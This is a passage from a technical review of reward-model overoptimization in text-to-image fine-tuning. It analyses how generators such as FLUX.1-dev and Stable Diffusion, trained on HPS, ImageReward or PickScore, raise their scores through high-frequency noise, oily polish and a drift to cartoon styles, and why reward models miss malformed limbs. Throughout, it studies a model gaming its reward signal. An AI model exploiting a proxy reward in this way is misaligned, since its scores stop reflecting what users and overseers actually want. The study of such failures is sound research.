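A reward model may also be unable to detect a waxy surface because its input resolution is too low. For example, it might take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for CLIP image encoders. Shrinking a 1024 by 1024 picture to that size reduces each side by a factor of about 4.6, so each input pixel averages roughly 21 original ones. The finest stripe pattern the smaller picture can represent repeats every two pixels, or about nine pixels in the original. Pores, fine hairs and film grain often vary over shorter distances, so the shrinking averages them into flat colour.

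A 512 by 512 picture keeps more fine texture, since each side shrinks by a factor of only 2.3 and patterns that repeat every five pixels or so survive. HPSv3 has no such fixed limit because it builds on Qwen2-VL, a network that accepts pictures of different sizes.

Detail too fine for the reward model to resolve doesn't affect the score, so training can smooth away pores or add very fine speckle without lowering it. This explains why a reward model might fail to prevent either defect, but not why training would produce one of them.

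The averaging also limits how gradients can create noise. When the code averages before it shrinks the image, neighbouring pixels receive almost the same gradient, so the reward cannot directly push the generator toward patterns finer than the limit. Any finer noise would have to be a side effect of changes to the generator or the decoder. Code that shrinks an image without averaging samples some pixels and skips others, so fine patterns can appear as coarse ones in the smaller image.

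### Noise after training on ImageReward

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues at Pinterest and MIT (2024) gave the clearest early account of the noisy case in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million prompts from real users to raise its ImageReward score. They compared their policy-gradient method, which needs only the score, with several others, including ReFL and DRaFT, which follow the gradient of the score.

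ReFL quickly reached high scores, but its pictures became over-detailed, with high-frequency noise that became visible as training progressed. Some of the detail may come from the prompts. Two of the three extra examples have prompts that include "highly detailed" or "extremely detailed", but the third prompt describes only a digital painting of a cyberpunk city in the style of Moebius. The diagnosis is based on looking at samples, not on measuring noise.

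| Model | Training signal | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | none | 0.170 | 5.783 | not ranked |
| ReFL | gradient | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT | gradient | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted | score only | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | score only | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

The ranking is based on 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison. ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score but came fourth in the ranking, ahead only of RAFT, which diverged during training. Zhang and colleagues suggested that methods with direct access to the reward model's gradient are more prone to this problem.

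Their comparison leaves room for other explanations. They trained ReFL with a learning rate five times that of their own method, and it ended with a much higher score, so it had also gone further from the base model. Their method included a strong safeguard as well. Alongside the reward, it kept training the generator on ordinary noise prediction with 12 million captioned images, which pulls the generator back towards the look of that data:

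$$L(\theta) = J(\theta) + \beta\, L_{\text{pre}}(\theta)$$

Here $J$ is the reward objective, $L_{\text{pre}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\beta$ is its weight. Without $L_{\text{pre}}$, their own model produced grainy, less realistic portraits after the same number of iterations, so training on the score alone can also produce grain.

### The same defect on a newer generator

Two years later, a similar look appeared with a stronger generator and a newer reward model. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FAIL*, trained FLUX.1-dev on the gradient of HPSv3 alone and saw severe oversaturation and unnatural high-frequency artifacts. Their aim was to prevent such defects by imitation. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generator's pictures from 13,000 pictures made by a stronger image model, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator can't tell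 apart:

$$V = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{reference}} \log D(x) \;+\; \operatorname{mean}_{\text{generated}} \log\big(1-D(x)\big)$$

The first mean is over the stronger model's pictures, and the second is over the generator's own. $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that picture $x$ came from the stronger model. Training the discriminator raises $V$, and training the generator lowers it. Unlike HPSv3, which stays frozen, the discriminator keeps learning. If the generator starts adding speckle that the stronger model's pictures lack, the discriminator soon learns to use it to identify generated images, and the generator does worse.

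| Training of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | UniGen-Bench | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.71 | 51.84 | 76.74 |
| HPSv3 gradient | 12.21 | 58.50 | 82.15 |
| HPSv3 gradient and discriminator | 12.94 | 60.88 | 84.49 |
| HPSv3 score only | 12.56 | 61.27 | 84.11 |
| HPSv3 score only and discriminator | 11.75 | 64.27 | 84.70 |

The noisy run still beat the untrained model on UniGen-Bench and DPG-Bench, which test whether a picture follows its prompt. The noise and oversaturation largely went away in the run that added the discriminator, which also had the highest HPSv3 score, 12.94, compared with 12.21 for the run on HPSv3 alone.

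This is some evidence against the idea that HPSv3 simply gives noisy pictures higher scores. If noise were the best way to raise the score, removing it should have lowered the score. The noise looks more like a shortcut that gradient updates reach early and that leaves the generator short of better solutions. The comparison is limited because each run lasted a few hundred steps, and a longer run on HPSv3 alone might have passed 12.94. Ma, Li and colleagues also judged the artifacts by eye.

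Passing the gradient only through late denoising steps may also make high-frequency artifacts worse, but they can occur without it. ReFL and DRaFT, in the versions that Zhang and colleagues used, restrict the gradient in this way. By those steps the composition is fixed, and most of what can still change is fine detail. But the method that Ma, Li and colleagues adapted for HPSv3 picks a noise level at random from the whole range, and it still produced high-frequency artifacts.

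### Small changes that raise the score

A better explanation borrows from work on adversarial examples, pictures with tiny pixel changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. For a small change $\delta$ to a picture $x$, the reward $r$ changes by approximately

$$r(x+\delta) - r(x) \approx \nabla_x r(x) \cdot \delta = \sum_i \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

A 512 by 512 picture has 786,432 colour values. Suppose the average slope of the reward model's score with respect to each value is 0.0001, ignoring sign. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score would add about $786{,}432 \times 0.0001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.79$. If the score follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the model would then predict that people prefer the new picture to the original 69% of the time, though a viewer could hardly see the difference. The direction that raises the score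 often changes from one group of pixels to the next, so the pattern looks like noise once it is strong enough to see.

Fine-tuning changes the weights a generator uses for every picture, not the pixels of one, so the pattern has to be one that the generator can produce repeatedly. Grain over a whole surface meets that condition better than a pattern tailored to one photograph.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They call a reward model sharp around a picture if a small change can lower its score a lot:

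$$S_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\right] \approx \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,r(x) - r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)\right]$$

The approximation takes one step of length $\rho$ against the gradient, so for small steps $S_1$ is roughly $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked $S_1$ during training, along with PickScore and ImageReward as proxies for human judgement. Higher sharpness correlated with lower PickScore (−0.802) and lower ImageReward (−0.669).

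The sharpness and quality measurements came from the same training run, so sharpness could have risen and quality fallen because both depend on training time. The correlation makes the adversarial account plausible but does not prove that sharpness caused the decline.

Their remedy trains on the lowest score near a picture instead of the score at the picture itself. The method moves each generated image a small step in the direction that lowers its score most, moves the generator's weights in their own worst direction, and computes the training gradient from there:

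$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r\big(x_0(x_T, c;\, \theta+\epsilon_\theta) + \delta_{x_0},\, c\big)\right]$$

In this formula, $x_T$ is the starting noise, $c$ the prompt, $\epsilon_\theta$ the change to the weights and $\delta_{x_0}$ the change to the picture. If one picture's score drops from 1.0 to 0.2 after such a step and another's drops only from 0.8 to 0.7, ordinary training still moves towards the first, whose advantage depends on a fragile pattern. The modified training moves towards the second, without any need to retrain the reward model.

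Kim and Sim added this to four gradient-based methods, all training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2. On the HPSv2 benchmark prompts, AlignProp gained the most. Without the change, it had raised HPSv2.1 from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With it, HPSv2.1 reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53. For DRaFT, the change raised HPSv2.1 from 26.87 to 28.28 and PickScore from 20.67 to 20.91. Ordinary ReFL had already improved both scores a good deal, and the change raised them modestly, HPSv2.1 from 34.95 to 35.81 and PickScore from 21.96 to 22.13.

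The higher score on the reward being trained shows that the change improved optimization, whether or not it also reduced defects. The results for DRTune, a fourth method, are harder to interpret because the paper gives its final ImageReward score as 1.452 in a table and 0.903 in the text. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare pictures from larger generators. The participants preferred the look of the modified version's pictures 57% to 65% of the time, but Kim and Sim say the study is too small for firm conclusions. Their main results do not include a measure of noise, so the evidence that flattening the reward removes high-frequency noise is indirect.

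### Does the training method decide between smooth and noisy?

These findings suggest a simple hypothesis that reward gradients lead to noise, while training on scores alone leads to smoothness. A gradient gives the direction in which each pixel should change, so following it can lead straight to a fragile pattern. With only a score for the whole picture, the generator has to produce such a pattern by chance before training can reinforce it.

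Ma, Li and colleagues tried three different networks as the discriminator. When the generator followed the discriminator's gradient, the final HPSv3 score ranged from 10.28 to 12.35 depending on the network. When it received only the discriminator's score, the range was 11.30 to 11.41. Gradient training was much more sensitive to the choice of network, which gives some support to the idea that it picks up that network's quirks.

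Following a reward model's gradient does not always produce noise. Ba and colleagues followed ImageReward's gradient and saw almost no change, while Zhang and colleagues followed it with ReFL and got noise. The average ImageReward score rose by 0.10 in the first study and by 1.12 in the second. The studies used different generators and prompts, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but an elevenfold difference suggests that how far training raises the score matters at least as much as whether it uses a gradient.

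The evidence for the second half of the hypothesis is weaker. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, score-only training on ImageReward produced pictures with finer details, vivid colours and high contrast. The score-only version of the method in *FAIL* improved fine-grained textures between steps 100 and 400, but the model collapsed after about 450 steps, while the gradient version was still improving at 2,000. *The Image as Its Own Reward* starts from the observation that score-based reinforcement learning also raises scores without improving the pictures, and it likewise uses a reward that keeps learning from reference images.

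The signs of a bias towards plain pictures come from how CLIP, BLIP and ImageReward score richer images, and that bias would affect either kind of training. Whether a generator's images end up smooth or noisy probably depends on the reward model, how strongly training optimizes for the reward, and what keeps the images close to real ones. The type of signal probably affects mainly how easily noise gets in.

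The closest to a fair comparison is between DRaFT and the score-only method of Zhang and colleagues, which reached similar ImageReward scores of 0.818 and 0.845. DRaFT scored lower than the base model on aesthetics, the score-only model scored higher, and people ranked the score-only model first. But DRaFT was trained without the ordinary training loss that restrained the score-only model, and the score-only model turned grainy when that loss was removed.

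## Why do limbs double, objects merge and shapes bend?

A person in a generated picture may have three arms, a racket may have a twisted frame, and two neighbouring figures may fuse into one. Ordinary generators already make such structural errors, although people often blame them on reward training. Most reward models' scores barely change when these errors appear, so training on those scores leaves many of the errors in place. Only a few studies have checked whether it also adds new ones.

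Hong and colleagues describe distorted shapes, duplicated or broken parts, and blended objects. Their reward-trained models produced bent tennis rackets, doubled limbs and, when the prompt asked for a person to the right of a bear, a human body joined to a bear's head. They call the failure universal because the same kinds of error appeared after training on HPS, on the object detector Grounding DINO, on ORM (a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt), and on HPS and the detector together.

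The generator studied, Janus-Pro, is autoregressive. It cannot revise an image code after choosing it, and each later code depends on the earlier ones, so it may carry on drawing a misplaced second arm. A diffusion model updates the whole picture at every step and settles the layout in the early steps, so its errors may arise differently. Janus-Pro's error rates are therefore weak evidence about diffusion models. The behaviour of the reward models is more likely to carry over, because a reward model scores only the finished picture, whichever generator made it.

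### Do reward models penalise malformed objects?

Hong and colleagues tested this on 202 pairs of pictures labelled by people. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but only one had an artifact. The researchers counted how often each model scored the clean picture higher, with a tie worth half a point.

| Scoring model | Clean higher | Tie | Flawed higher | Accuracy | Clean share without ties |
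|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 42% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 | 40% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 | 51% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward (vision-language model) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 78% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 74% |

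Random choice on 202 pairs would pick the clean picture between 87 and 115 times in about 95% of attempts. HPS and DeQA fall inside that range, so the test doesn't show that either can tell clean pictures from flawed ones. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA fall below it, which means they tended to score the flawed picture higher. The evidence is stronger for MANIQA, because random choice would give a result that far from an even split about 0.4% of the time, compared with 2% for the aesthetic predictor. One 2% result among eight models is not very surprising.

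When ImageReward, UnifiedReward, the detector and ORM gave the two pictures different scores, each usually scored the clean one higher, by a margin that chance would produce at most about once in a thousand tries. But three of the four often gave both pictures the same score. The detector did so in 71% of pairs, probably because a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket.

When a distorted picture and a clean one get the same score, the reward neither encourages nor discourages the distortion. Suppose a GRPO group has four pictures that score 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4 on the detector. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the two high-scoring pictures each receive a signal of +1 and the others −1. If one of the high-scoring pictures has a bent racket, it receives the same +1 as the clean one. Training can still make bent rackets more or less common as a side effect of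 other changes, but the detector does not correct them.

HPS has the same average effect for a different reason. It never tied, so it pushed towards one picture in every pair, but almost as often towards the flawed picture as the better one. These pushes roughly cancel if they are random, but not if HPS consistently scores one kind of error higher and another lower. The overall count cannot show which is the case. A score that favours flawed pictures, as MANIQA did here, is worse than either, because training on it could make the errors more common.

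The pairs may also differ in more than the flaw, because two pictures generated separately from one prompt usually have different colours, poses and backgrounds. Any of these could decide the score. *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from a clean picture and damaging only one area, such as a hand. Outside that area, the two pictures in a pair have a structural similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. Running the same reward models on pairs like these would show whether the models respond to the flaw itself.

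*Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) reports an earlier, less favourable result for ImageReward on other generators. It used 4,180 pictures of people from SDXL, DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, of which 2,917 had at least one body error. HPSv2 and ImageReward both did worse than chance at ranking the flawed pictures below the others. The pictures came from different prompts, however, so the result could reflect scenes that score well but are hard to draw, such as several people interacting. Hong and colleagues compared pictures made from the same prompt, so their 0.68 for ImageReward is a better guide to how it behaves within a GRPO group.

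Reward models may miss structural errors partly because many are small. In a benchmark that Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) built for *Diagnose-to-Generate*, the median box around a structural error covers about 1,224 pixels, roughly a 35 by 35 square. That is about 0.1% of a 1024 by 1024 picture, and shrinking the picture to 224 by 224 leaves a patch about 8 pixels wide. A malformed finger could easily disappear at that size. Low resolution doesn't explain why larger errors are missed, such as a bear's head on a human body, which would still be visible.

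### Turning a question into a reward

Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains artifacts. The score is the probability of "no", relative to the combined probability of "yes" and "no":

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the picture scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Unlike the detector's output, this score varies continuously, so two pictures seldom tie.

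Hong and colleagues kept the vision-language model's weights fixed and changed only the wording of its question. They started with about 200 labelled pictures and a plain question about unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure collected the pictures the model got wrong, generated comments on why the question had failed, and used them to rewrite the question. It then scored every version by the probability the model gave to the correct labels, kept the best few and repeated the cycle. One resulting question lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

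ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, lower in 39 and the same in 2, an accuracy of 0.80. That figure may be too high, because Hong and colleagues describe one small curated dataset and no separate test set, so some of the test pictures may also have influenced the question.

The vision-language model performs much worse without a refined question. *MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that it detected only 36% of flawed pictures, while the team's own version, trained on a much larger labelled collection, detected 64%. Neither figure is directly comparable with 0.80, because deciding whether one picture is flawed is harder than ranking two pictures. *ArtifactLens* (2026), which combines several artifact datasets into one test, also argues that a few hundred labels are enough for a vision-language model to detect artifacts.

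### What ArtifactReward changed

Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of their training setups and to T2I-R1, an existing method that combines several rewards. They measured the results on WISE, where GPT-4o rates each picture and the overall score is weighted 70% for consistency with the prompt, 20% for realism and 10% for aesthetics. In the table, each arrow goes from training without ArtifactReward to training with it.

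| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Overall, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Overall, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.359 → 0.380 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.329 → 0.382 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.370 → 0.396 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
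| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.379 → 0.401 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.516 → 0.523 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.392 → 0.404 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.516 → 0.535 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in all ten comparisons, but it lowered aesthetic scores somewhat when HPS was the other reward. The 7B model's score fell from 0.653 to 0.582.

Training on HPS alone raised judged realism on the 1-billion-parameter model but lowered it on the 7-billion-parameter model, from 0.547 to 0.475. Both models ended up at nearly the same level. This may be because HPS pulls generators towards a particular look, which is more realistic than the small model's ordinary pictures but less realistic than the large model's. Two models are too few to confirm this, but they show that the effect of a reward depends on the quality of the base model.

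The realism gains are weak evidence about limbs. The refined question also covers lighting, and Hong and colleagues credit part of the improvement to less saturated colour. GPT-4o's judgment is also a problem, because Wang, Zhang and Zhang found that it ranked body errors at close to chance on pictures from more advanced generators. The WISE results show that GPT-4o rated the pictures as more realistic, but they don't measure whether there were fewer extra arms.

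### Did training create the errors?

Hong and colleagues' example pictures compare training with and without ArtifactReward, but don't include the base model. Judging by their scores, ordinary reward training seems to have mostly failed to remove errors that were already there. None of the usual rewards noticeably raised the ArtifactReward score. A second benchmark, EvalAlign, uses a vision-language model to rate how faithfully a picture's content matches reality. The base models scored 0.764 (1B) and 0.869 (7B). Training without ArtifactReward changed the 1B score by between −0.008 and +0.020 and the 7B score by between −0.016 and +0.037. With ArtifactReward added, the 1B model scored 0.11 to 0.17 above its base and the 7B model 0.06 to 0.20 above.

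If reward training had created many new malformed objects, faithfulness should have dropped much further, but the measure is broad and could miss a rise in one kind of error. The 7B results are also identical to four decimal places for training on the detector alone and training on HPS with the detector, which suggests a copying mistake.

Widely used diffusion and flow models already make these errors often. Wang, Hu and colleagues had people label 343,269 pictures from several generators. The share with artifacts ranged from 37.0% for FLUX.1-dev to 60.4% for Stable Diffusion 3. About 62% of the flawed pictures had abnormal human anatomy, and 36% had implausible interactions between elements, most often overlaps that merged two things. Some of these models may have had preference training.

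Li, Gao and colleagues made the most direct comparison of flow models before and after reward training. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, two GRPO methods that use one score for the whole picture, and repeated the Flow-GRPO run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A separate network, ARGUS, then checked pictures from 800 prompts about people, animals, interactions and complex objects. A picture counted as a success only if it showed the requested subject without a structural error. FID measures the distance between a set of generated pictures and a set of reference images, so lower is better.

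| Generator and training | Success rate | Human preference score against base | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, base | 62.2% | – | 18.42 |
| FLUX.1-dev, Flow-GRPO | 69.5% | 42.1% | 24.50 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | 71.6% | 47.8% | 22.10 |
| FLUX.1-dev, penalty on flawed regions | 85.6% | 82.5% | 18.35 |
| SD3.5 Medium, base | 54.8% | – | 20.15 |
| SD3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | 58.2% | – | 26.40 |
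| SD3.5 Medium, penalty on flawed regions | 81.5% | – | 20.10 |

Whole-image training slightly reduced structural errors. With one picture per prompt, the 7.3-point gain for FLUX.1-dev under Flow-GRPO is about three standard errors, while the 3.4-point gain for Stable Diffusion 3.5 could be chance. According to HumanRefiner, a detector built for human figures, the share of error-free FLUX.1-dev pictures barely changed, rising from 42.2% to 44.5%. That result is doubtful, because Wang, Zhang and Zhang found that HumanRefiner marked an average of nearly 14 supposed errors per picture on 600 real portraits, mostly with low confidence.

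Human evaluators were less positive, giving the Flow-GRPO pictures a preference score of 42.1%, where 50% would be an even match. They were told to judge structure first, and overall appearance only when structure was similar. The worse FID suggests that appearance had declined, which could have decided many of those cases. Even so, the human result makes it hard to claim that whole-image training clearly improved anatomy.

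Overoptimization can also lower quality without leaving malformed objects. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained a generator to raise its own estimate of how well each picture matched the prompt. Its GenEval score fell by 7.6 points even with the judging part frozen, and by 9.4 when training could change that part too. The pictures stayed coherent but got the content wrong. One showed a cat looking at the viewer instead of facing a window, and another showed a van instead of a white truck.

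Some evidence suggests that long training can damage shapes that were sound before. *Nabla-R2D3* (2025), a study of diffusion models that generate 3D objects, shows two animals whose feet became unnatural after too much fine-tuning, alongside the pretrained model's versions. *PAST* (2026) also warns that putting too much weight on aesthetics or prompt matching can make image generators distort structure. These sources show that the damage is possible, but not how common it is.

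### Telling the generator where the error is

A single score for the whole picture gives little information about where a fault is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same point about localised distortions. If a picture has beautiful lighting and a six-fingered hand, its score may still be high, and training then reinforces the hand along with the lighting.

Li, Gao and colleagues therefore had ARGUS draw boxes around structural errors and subtracted a penalty only in those areas:

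$$R^{(h,w)} = R_{\text{image}} - \lambda\, M^{(h,w)}$$

Here $R_{\text{image}}$ is the ordinary score for the whole picture, $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, and $M^{(h,w)}$ is close to 1 at positions inside a flawed area and close to 0 far from it. GRPO then compares the pictures in a group position by position.

Comparing pictures patch by patch is meaningless if one has a hand where another has sky. The method therefore starts every picture in a group from the same noise and adds randomness only in the later generation steps, after the layout has settled. Matching patches then moved by an average of 1.8 pixels, compared with more than 15 when randomness was present throughout.

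The success rate on FLUX.1-dev rose to 85.6%, with FID almost unchanged. When the researchers allowed randomness from the start, the rate fell to 70.3%, barely above the 69.5% of ordinary Flow-GRPO. Locating the errors therefore helped little unless the pictures in a group also lined up. ARGUS supplied both the penalty and this success rate, but HumanRefiner also reported more error-free pictures (74.8%, against 42.2% for the base model) and a human preference score of 82.5%.

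Li, Shi and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev and SDXL with a form of DPO on their pairs of clean and locally damaged pictures. Ordinary DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two pictures, and their experiments suggested that an excessive gap can harm overall quality even as anatomy improves. They instead set a fixed target $\tau$ for the gap $\delta$ and trained the generator to minimise $(\delta - \tau)^2$, which also penalises gaps beyond the target.

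## Is the drift away from photographs a fault or what people prefer?

After long reward training, a generator asked for a photograph often produces something closer to a computer rendering or an illustration. The lighting looks polished, skin shines as if oiled, and the people are younger and better looking than those the base model drew. When the prompt names no style, the generator may switch to cartoons.

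A polished portrait isn't wrong in the way a doubled limb is. Reward models learn from people's choices, so the drift might mean either that the score no longer matches what people like or that it closely matches the majority's taste.

### What the drift looks like

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a clear case of this drift. The study built a reward model on the internal features of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons, and used it to fine-tune the same generator with a faster version of Flow-GRPO. At first the trained score rose together with PickScore, which was not used in training. Later PickScore levelled off or fell. By step 780 the generator tended to draw anime or illustrations whenever the prompt didn't specify a realistic or photographic picture.

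Ye, Zhu and colleagues saw a similar shift in *RealGen* (2025) when they fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and on HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2. Both runs moved towards cartoonish or artistic styles. Portraits had oily skin both before and after the training. *PortraitGen* (2026) also mentions over-smoothed, oily skin in FLUX and in Qwen-Image, another popular generator.

The wording of a reward can also change the style. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) combined PickScore with questions for a vision-language model. PickScore alone produced a somewhat muted, recognisably AI-generated look. Adding a question about professional quality often led to non-photographic styles, while asking whether the image looked photorealistic led mostly to realistic lighting and a consistent look.

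### The case that the score is wrong

The best evidence for an error in the score comes from a human study by Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with several methods, including their own, SRPO. Ten trained annotators and three experts then graded pictures from 500 prompts as excellent, good, pass or fail, with five people for each prompt. The table gives the share of excellent grades.

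| Training of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

Each of the first four training methods raised the HPSv2.1 score but received fewer excellent grades overall than the untrained model. SRPO did not change the score and received more than five times as many excellent grades as the untrained model. If HPSv2.1 measured what these annotators valued, the ranking should have been roughly the reverse.

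The drop in realism for the ordinary methods is less certain than the gain for SRPO. Realism fell from 8.2% to 5.3% under DanceGRPO, which would be about four standard errors if all 2,500 grades per method were independent. But five people graded each picture, and people grading the same picture tend to agree. If they always agreed, the fall would be only 1.8 standard errors, while SRPO's gain would still be about 12.

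The study has other weaknesses. Shen and colleagues were testing their own method, and they wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT, although they ran DanceGRPO with its official settings. Experts trained the annotators and the team resolved disagreements, so the grades reflect shared criteria more than the public's unprompted taste. The realism grade also covered visible artifacts. Only a quarter of the prompts came from the benchmark's photo category, so a high overall grade doesn't always mean someone asked for a photograph and got one.

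A rival group's results support the gain in realism. Ye and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the more realistic picture in each pair, and it chose SRPO's pictures over real photographs 40.7% of the time, compared with 12.6% for FLUX.1-dev's. Ye and colleagues considered SRPO's aesthetics a weakness, whereas the annotators in the SRPO study rated its aesthetics even more highly than its realism.

### Scoring one picture against two prompts

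Like CLIPScore, HPSv2.1 compares a vector for the picture, $f(x)$, with one for the prompt, $C$, and its score is proportional to their dot product. SRPO scores each picture twice. It adds a phrase for the desired look to the prompt, which gives a vector $C_1$, and a phrase for the unwanted look, which gives $C_2$. It then trains on the difference:

$$r_{\text{SRP}}(x) = f(x)^{\top}(C_1 - C_2)$$

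For their own measure of realism, Shen and colleagues used the phrases "Realistic photo" and "CG Render", where CG stands for computer graphics.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two scores have in common. If $C_1 = b + a$ and $C_2 = b - a$, where $b$ is the shared part and $a$ separates photographs from renderings, the reward is $2f(x)^{\top}a$. Suppose a glossy picture scores 0.31 with the photo phrase and 0.32 with the rendering phrase, while a plain snapshot scores 0.28 and 0.25. Training on the photo score alone would favour the glossy picture, but training on the difference favours the snapshot, by +0.03 to −0.01.

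SRPO also lets the reward train the early generation steps, which set the layout, whereas ReFL and DRaFT are limited to the last few steps. It adds known noise to a finished picture and has the network predict only a small part of the noise to remove, so it can recover the picture accurately even from a very noisy state. The table shows that this part of the method, called Direct-Align, did not improve realism on its own, so most of the improvement came from the paired prompts.

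Asking the base model for realism doesn't work as well as training it with SRPO. Shen and colleagues added words about realism to 200 photo prompts for FLUX.1-dev, and human evaluators still preferred the pictures the SRPO model made without them.

HPSv2.1 therefore contains enough information to distinguish photographs from renderings, but its ordinary score gives the difference little weight. On the measure built from the two phrases, DanceGRPO lowered the generator's average from 0.463 to 0.414, moving its pictures towards renderings. SRPO raised the average to 0.505, but it was optimizing something close to this measure, so the human grades are better evidence of its success.

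The paired prompts can't remove a bias that differs between the two phrases. If HPSv2.1 associated the word "photo" mainly with polished stock images, the difference would still favour polish. The method also depends on how often a word appears in the reward model's training prompts. "Painting", the most frequent style word, gave the best results, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like artifacts.

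### The case that the score is right

Preference models do what their developers trained them to do. PickScore predicted web users' choices slightly better than human experts did, and nobody asked those users to pick the picture that looked most like a photograph. Most people may like flattering light and vivid scenes, just as many like retouched portraits. A company that wants satisfied users could reasonably make that look the default.

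Even critics of preference training accept part of this argument. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against training every generator towards one standard of beauty. But they agree that a population has an average taste and that reward models reflect it, and they don't call this behaviour a technical failure. They object that the average replaces the wishes of the person using the generator.

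The more people agree, the better their average preference represents any one of them. Shen and colleagues cite earlier reports that annotators agreed 65.7% of the time on ImageReward's test set and 59.7% on HPSv2's dataset, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of the size of the majority. Suppose the same share $p$ of people prefers the more popular picture in every pair. Two people agree if both choose the popular picture or both choose the other one, so the rate of agreement is

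$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement rate of 65.7% gives $p \approx 0.78$, and 59.7% gives $p \approx 0.72$. Real pairs vary from nearly unanimous to close to even, but on this estimate even a perfect model of majority taste would mispredict about 22% to 28% of individual choices.

Reward training turns that moderate majority into much more uniform output. If 72% of people prefer a polished portrait and 28% prefer a plain one, a generator that matched the spread of taste would make plain portraits 28% of the time. A generator trained to raise the score moves towards making the polished one every time, because it always scores higher. So a strong drift doesn't show that people have a strong preference, and it can happen even if the reward model predicts the majority preference perfectly.

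The way developers collect preference data can make the majority look larger than it is. According to Guo and colleagues, HPSv3's developers accepted only annotators who matched professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. Almost 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. The filtering gives cleaner labels but removes the pairs on which people disagree, including many where a minority likes something unconventional.

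### When someone asks for an imperfect photograph

Majority taste can justify a default style, but it's a poor reason to reject a picture that matches an explicit request. Guo and colleagues tested this with deliberately imperfect photographs. They used AI models to select 2,928 images with blur, grain, harsh exposure or similar effects from AVA, a dataset of pictures from photography websites. Another model wrote two captions for each image, one describing the content and the effect, and one describing only the content.

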